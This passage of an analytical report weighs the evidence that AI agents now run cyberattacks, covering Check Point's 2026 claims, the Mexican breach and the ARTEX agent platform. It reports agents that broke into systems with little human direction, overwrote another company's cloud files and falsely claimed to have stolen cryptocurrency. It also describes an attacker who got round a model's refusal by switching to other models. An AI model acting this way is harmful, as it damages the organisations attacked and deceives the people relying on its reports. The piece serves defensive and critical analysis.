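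The other prominent figure is the share of employee prompts that are "high-risk", meaning they send sensitive company, personal or regulated data to an outside AI service. It rose from 2 to 4 percent. Check Point Research says this happened "in a year", and the press release uses "year-on-year", but the data cover the eight months from October 2025 to May 2026. Most of these leaks involve no attacker. Check Point Research writes that the biggest leaks are a side effect of normal, approved use.

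| Figure | What Check Point measured | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long malicious prompts, up about fivefold in two months | Suspicious text sent to AI systems | Target |
| High-risk prompts, up from 2% to 4% | Sensitive data in employees' prompts | Office tool |
| 87–93% of organisations each month | Organisations with at least one high-risk prompt | Office tool |
| 70 prompts per user in May, up from 56 in December | Ordinary use of AI | Office tool |
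| 428 of about 46,500 published code packages | Packages that accidentally included a Claude Code settings file | Programming tool |
| 40% of 10,000 servers | Security weaknesses in servers that connect AI agents to other software | Possible target |

In the chapter that promotes Check Point's products, Check Point Research writes that attackers made every targeted attack in the report more precise by using information they already had, and that much of this information had leaked through employees' AI tools. The published accounts of the five live attacks don't support this. They describe known software flaws, reused passwords and stolen keys, and none traces a break-in to something an employee typed into a chatbot.

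The chapter on identity contains no count of AI-run intrusions either. It reports that, in a controlled study, people with unusual skill at recognising faces identified 41 percent of AI-generated faces as fake, while ordinary viewers identified 30 percent. It also reports that one seller produced more than 10,000 fake identity documents, and it describes chatbots that pose as financial advisers and keep investment scams going with little human involvement. Those scams are automated crime, but the chatbots talk to victims and do not break into networks.

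Even the chapter on attacks has no count of AI-run attacks. The closest figure comes from a breach that leaked the payment details of more than 19,000 customers of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. But a subscription doesn't show that the customer carried out an attack. The chapter also reports more than 330 published victims of the Gentlemen ransomware group, but that total covers all the group's attacks, regardless of AI's role.

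Security Boulevard reports that CrowdStrike, another security company, found an 89 percent increase in 2025 in operations by attackers who use AI. The figure covers any attacker "enabled by" AI, so a group that translates its phishing emails with a chatbot could count as much as one that has an AI agent act on its own inside a network. The increase suggests that attackers' use of AI is growing quickly, but it doesn't show that AI is running more of the attacks.

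### Why victims rarely see the AI

Finkelstein acknowledges that in most of the July report's cases, an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victim, revealed AI's role. This is probably the report's most important admission for judging how common AI-run attacks are. If victims cannot tell that an AI attacked them, a company that protects them cannot count such attacks, however many customers it has.

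The report contradicts itself slightly on this point. In its Mexico case study, Check Point Research writes that AI's role came to light through the attacker's own mistake, "as with the other cases in this chapter". But neither the GTG-1002 campaign nor the one-hour database theft came to light that way.

The discovery was also partly luck. Gambit came across the Mexican breach while testing new ways of hunting for attackers, according to Security Boulevard. Without the files from the attacker's servers, the agencies might still have found the intruder, but they would probably have assumed a person was typing.

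Existing statistics on break-ins must therefore include some AI-run attacks that investigators recorded as the work of people. A victim can discover an intrusion, count the stolen files and repair the damage without learning whether a person or an AI chose the commands. Counting intrusions wouldn't reveal the shift to AI either if attackers used it only for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand, because the total wouldn't rise.

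AI providers can see much more, but only on their own services. Criminals steal access to other people's AI accounts and resell it, which is called LLMjacking. Check Point Research writes that logins for AI services were the most common type of credential stolen in the Bissa Scanner campaign, and that using such a login makes an attack appear to come from the account's real owner. The number of banned accounts therefore doesn't measure the number of attackers, since one criminal could use twenty stolen accounts, and some of the accounts could belong to innocent people.

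### Hidden attacks and striking cases

The published cases are a biased sample, and some of the biases make AI-run attacks look rarer than they are. Careful attackers lock their servers, while others use models whose providers do not publish what they find, or run models on their own machines, where no provider monitors them. In its March digest, Check Point Research acknowledged that this makes the scale of the shift hard to measure. Most of its visible evidence came from criminal forums, where those posting about AI were mainly unsophisticated.

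Other biases make AI-run attacks look more common or more autonomous than they are. A security company gets little attention for reporting that a person broke into a network with an old password, while an intrusion that involves an AI agent gets a technical report, a blog post and press coverage. Several companies may then retell it, as Check Point did with the Mexican breach, which can make a few attacks look like many.

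Unsupervised agents may also be easier to catch. CybersecAsia describes an attacker who ran a DeepSeek model inside an open-source agent program, controlled it through the messaging app Telegram and let it work with little or no human intervention. In one session in May 2026, the agent looked for systems with a particular flaw, found 84 candidates, determined that none had the settings the attack needed and widened its search. The operation became public because the AI exposed its own working files by mistake, which a person watching closely might have prevented. If unsupervised agents are easier to catch, published cases will make the typical attack look more autonomous than it is.

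Changes in how analysts label attacks could also make AI use appear to rise. Check Point Research advises assuming by default that AI helped build an attacker's tools. Analysts who follow that advice will record more AI involvement next year even if attackers change nothing.

Nobody knows how much the two kinds of bias cancel out. Suppose four AI-run attacks have become public. The total would be about 20 if one in five comes to light, or about 2,000 if one in 500 does. Both totals fit the evidence in the July report equally well.

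### Have ordinary criminals adopted it?

In July, very little evidence supported Check Point's claim that AI-run attacks had spread from states to ordinary criminals. The espionage campaign was the state case. Of the other four live attacks, Bissa Scanner and the FortiGate campaign were AI-assisted rather than AI-run, and nobody identified the person behind the database theft. Only the Mexican breach remains. Check Point Research calls its attacker "financially motivated", but even in that attack a person gave the AI frequent instructions.

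The cases don't clearly show a spread from states to criminals either. Anthropic's disclosure of a state hacking campaign came first, in November 2025, but the Mexican attacker started preparing that same month, and Bissa Scanner was already running in September, when Anthropic detected the spies. Criminals and state hackers may have started using coding agents at about the same time, since anyone could buy them.

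To show that AI-run attacks are spreading, researchers would have to look for them in the same way at two different times and find more the second time. Anthropic came closest with its analysis of 832 banned accounts, and found only a slight shift towards work inside victims' networks. The number of public cases rose in the first half of 2026, but researchers had more reason to look for them after November 2025.

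The evidence for a spread became stronger that autumn, with Anthropic's September report and the UK cyber agency's warning about AI-assisted attacks.

### What the sources gain, and who has checked them

Check Point tends to make its strongest claims about AI where it promotes its products. In the report, Finkelstein writes that the expertise barrier has been "compressing steadily", while in the press release he says it "is disappearing". In the announcement of a product called Agentic Exposure Validation, Yochai Corem of Check Point goes further, saying that frontier models "are attacking critical vulnerabilities at scale, without human steering", and presents the product as the company's answer. None of the five live attacks in the July report fits that description. The report ends by telling heads of security that they can succeed with its insights and "the suggested Check Point products".

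In November 2026, attackers hacked servers running Check Point's security management software at organisations in several industries and countries. *Check Point Security Management Servers Hacked in AI-Assisted Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacks came from 99 network addresses. It calls the campaign "AI-assisted", which is a weaker description than "AI-run". Check Point may learn more from these attacks than from other companies' cases, because they involve its own product. But any company in that position would rather blame an unusually capable attacker than a weakness in its software.

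Gambit, founded in 2024, used the Mexican breach to introduce itself to the public, so it benefited from a dramatic case. Anthropic's interests are more mixed, because news that criminals use Claude is embarrassing, but catching them makes the company look vigilant and its models look powerful. Anthropic confirmed that it had banned the accounts behind the breach, and its spokesperson added that its latest model had tools to disrupt such activity, according to Security Boulevard.

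All three companies benefit if people believe AI-run attacks are a serious threat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals with opposing interests would be. Findings that make a company's own story less dramatic deserve extra weight. Examples are Trend Micro's view that Claude was mainly an assistant in the Mexican breach and Amazon's description of AI as a force multiplier in the FortiGate campaign.

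Outsiders have checked the Mexican breach more thoroughly than the other cases. They have had little to check for GTG-1002 without indicators of compromise, and Sysdig is the main source for the database theft. Better checking would do little to show how common AI-run attacks are, because confirming one attack does not reveal how many others happened.

### ARTEX on 2,557 systems

In November 2026, Check Point published the kind of first-hand evidence that its July report lacked. *Inside ARTEX* (2026) describes ARTEX, a platform that connects language models to hacking tools and lets a team of AI agents plan an attack, run it and record the results. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user chooses one. A Chinese developer released it for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

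The developer put ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November. Greig (2026) gives the date as August in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Either date is too late for ARTEX to be evidence for Check Point's July claim. After reports that criminals had used ARTEX against South Korean banks, the developer denied responsibility for their crimes and withdrew the code in October. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

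Check Point found 2,557 systems that were hosting ARTEX or had hosted it, and 1,608 of them were live and open to the internet during the study. In *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, Gibson (2026) summarises the research and adds that many more copies probably run behind firewalls, where a scan can't find them. Ten of the systems were misconfigured and exposed their entire databases, which showed the models people had used, the instructions they had given the agents and what the agents did.

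| Evidence | Number of systems | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX present now or in the past | 2,557 | Someone installed it |
| Live and open to the internet | 1,608 | It was running during the study |
| Full database exposed | 10 | Which goals people set and what the agents did |

The number of installations doesn't measure the number of attacks, because a console may belong to a professional tester, a student, a researcher studying the tool or someone who tried it once and forgot about it. The only reliable difference between a tester and a criminal is whether the target agreed, which an internet scan cannot show. Check Point could read the instructions on only ten of the 2,557 systems, or 0.4 percent. Its claim that cybercriminals are "increasingly" adopting ARTEX is probably true, but the number of installations doesn't show what share of its users are criminals.

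The number of attacks could also exceed the number of installations, because a criminal can use one console to attack many organisations. One criminal can also run several consoles. The FBI also reports more than 1,600 exposed consoles, but that figure comes from outside researchers, so it may be Check Point's count or a similar one. According to the alert, ARTEX gained between 1,500 and 2,000 stars on GitHub within ten weeks. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use.

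### What the operator consoles showed

The exposed databases show that people mostly set a goal and left the agents to work. According to Gibson, the people then did little more than check progress, ask whether the agents had broken into a target and occasionally change priorities. The agents looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and decided what to attempt next. This closely fits the definition of an AI-run operation and is the clearest published evidence of "minimal human direction" in criminal attacks.

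*36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), from the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports how long individual campaigns lasted and what they cost. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the number of tokens a model processes.

| Goal | Duration | AI use | What the agents obtained | What was usable |
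|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal certificates for signing iPhone apps | 14–29 October | 36 billion tokens, about $700–1,500 | More than 300 certificates with passwords | 3 certificates |
| Steal cryptocurrency | 4 days | 167.5 million tokens | 230 reported findings | No money |
| Take over accounts for the game Honor of Kings | 5 days | About $180–360 | More than 190,000 sets of login details | An estimated 6,000 accounts |

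The cryptocurrency campaign has the most impressive autonomy figures. After the attacker set 292 objectives, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages without another prompt, or nearly 1,400 per objective. The Mexican attacker typed about one prompt for every five commands, but the two ratios aren't comparable because agents can send each other many messages without running a command. The messages averaged about 420 tokens, so many were presumably short.

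How independently the agents worked also depends on who wrote the 292 objectives. If the attacker wrote each one separately, the agents had a good deal of direction before they started. But the attacker may have pasted in a list of websites with one instruction for all of them, in which case a single decision started the whole campaign. The published summaries don't show which happened, but the second seems likelier because all the agents had the same task of moving money to the attacker's digital wallet.

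The agents earned nothing from that campaign, and the attacker's wallet stayed empty. Some of them reported stealing cryptocurrency when a website's software had only returned a positive reply. Claude made similar false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign, but people reviewed its work. In the ARTEX campaign, low human involvement gave the agents a lot of freedom, and probably also meant that nobody corrected them.

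They could still do harm. While looking for a way into a wallet that held about $600,000, the agents found exposed keys to another company's cloud storage. Antipov reports that they used the keys to overwrite files belonging to a service that distributes iPhone apps, which could have let the attacker replace apps with malicious versions. The owners restored the original file, and the researchers recorded no theft of funds. The agents found this route themselves, much as Claude identified the industrial gateway at the Mexican water utility. Unlike Claude, they went on to change a live system.

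The ten databases are not a random sample. They belonged to people who had failed to secure their own consoles and who are probably more likely than others to leave agents unattended. More careful criminals might supervise their agents closely and get better results. The targets were also unusual. Many were gambling sites, cryptocurrency services and grey-market sellers of app certificates, which may have weaker security than a bank and less reason to call the police.

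The attackers' choice of models helps explain why AI companies might miss these attacks. DeepSeek's models were the most common, and only three of the ten consoles had American models set up. Gibson reports that the researchers saw a model refuse in only one case, when an attacker was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That attacker then switched to Chinese models, so Anthropic could have seen the first part of the operation but not the rest. Refusals may therefore make attacks less visible to the companies that report on them most.

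### Confirmed ARTEX attacks

The FBI says that various malicious groups have successfully used ARTEX against real organisations since at least August 2026, in ten sectors including finance, government and healthcare. (Greig reports this as "dozens of critical sectors".) The attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and gave the attackers access to the accounts of more than 2,250 downstream organisations, though they may not have used that access in every account.

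The alert makes Check Point's account more credible, because the FBI has no security product to sell. But it is only partly independent, since the FBI cites published research throughout. Antipov also reports that CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to espionage, and that Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, found signs of an autonomous break-in that took about three hours. These sources show that both criminals and spies were using the platform by autumn 2026, which supports the claim of a spread much better than the cases Check Point had in July.

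The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks, and ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) repeated the point in December. Check Point's cases suggest that a person with little skill can now start a campaign against hundreds of targets for a few hundred dollars, but may get only three working certificates or an empty wallet from it. Failed attacks still matter to the targets, because an attacker who spends so little can afford to try again.

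ARTEX may also make AI-run attacks easier to count. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds, along with odd strings of text and internal task labels left by the platform. Huntress, which monitors customers' computers for signs of attack, presents these as traces that defenders can look for. A security company could search its own telemetry for them and report how many customers ARTEX users had attacked, which would be a far better measure than the number of consoles on the internet. The count would still leave out attacks run with other agents or with copies of ARTEX that attackers had edited to remove the traces.
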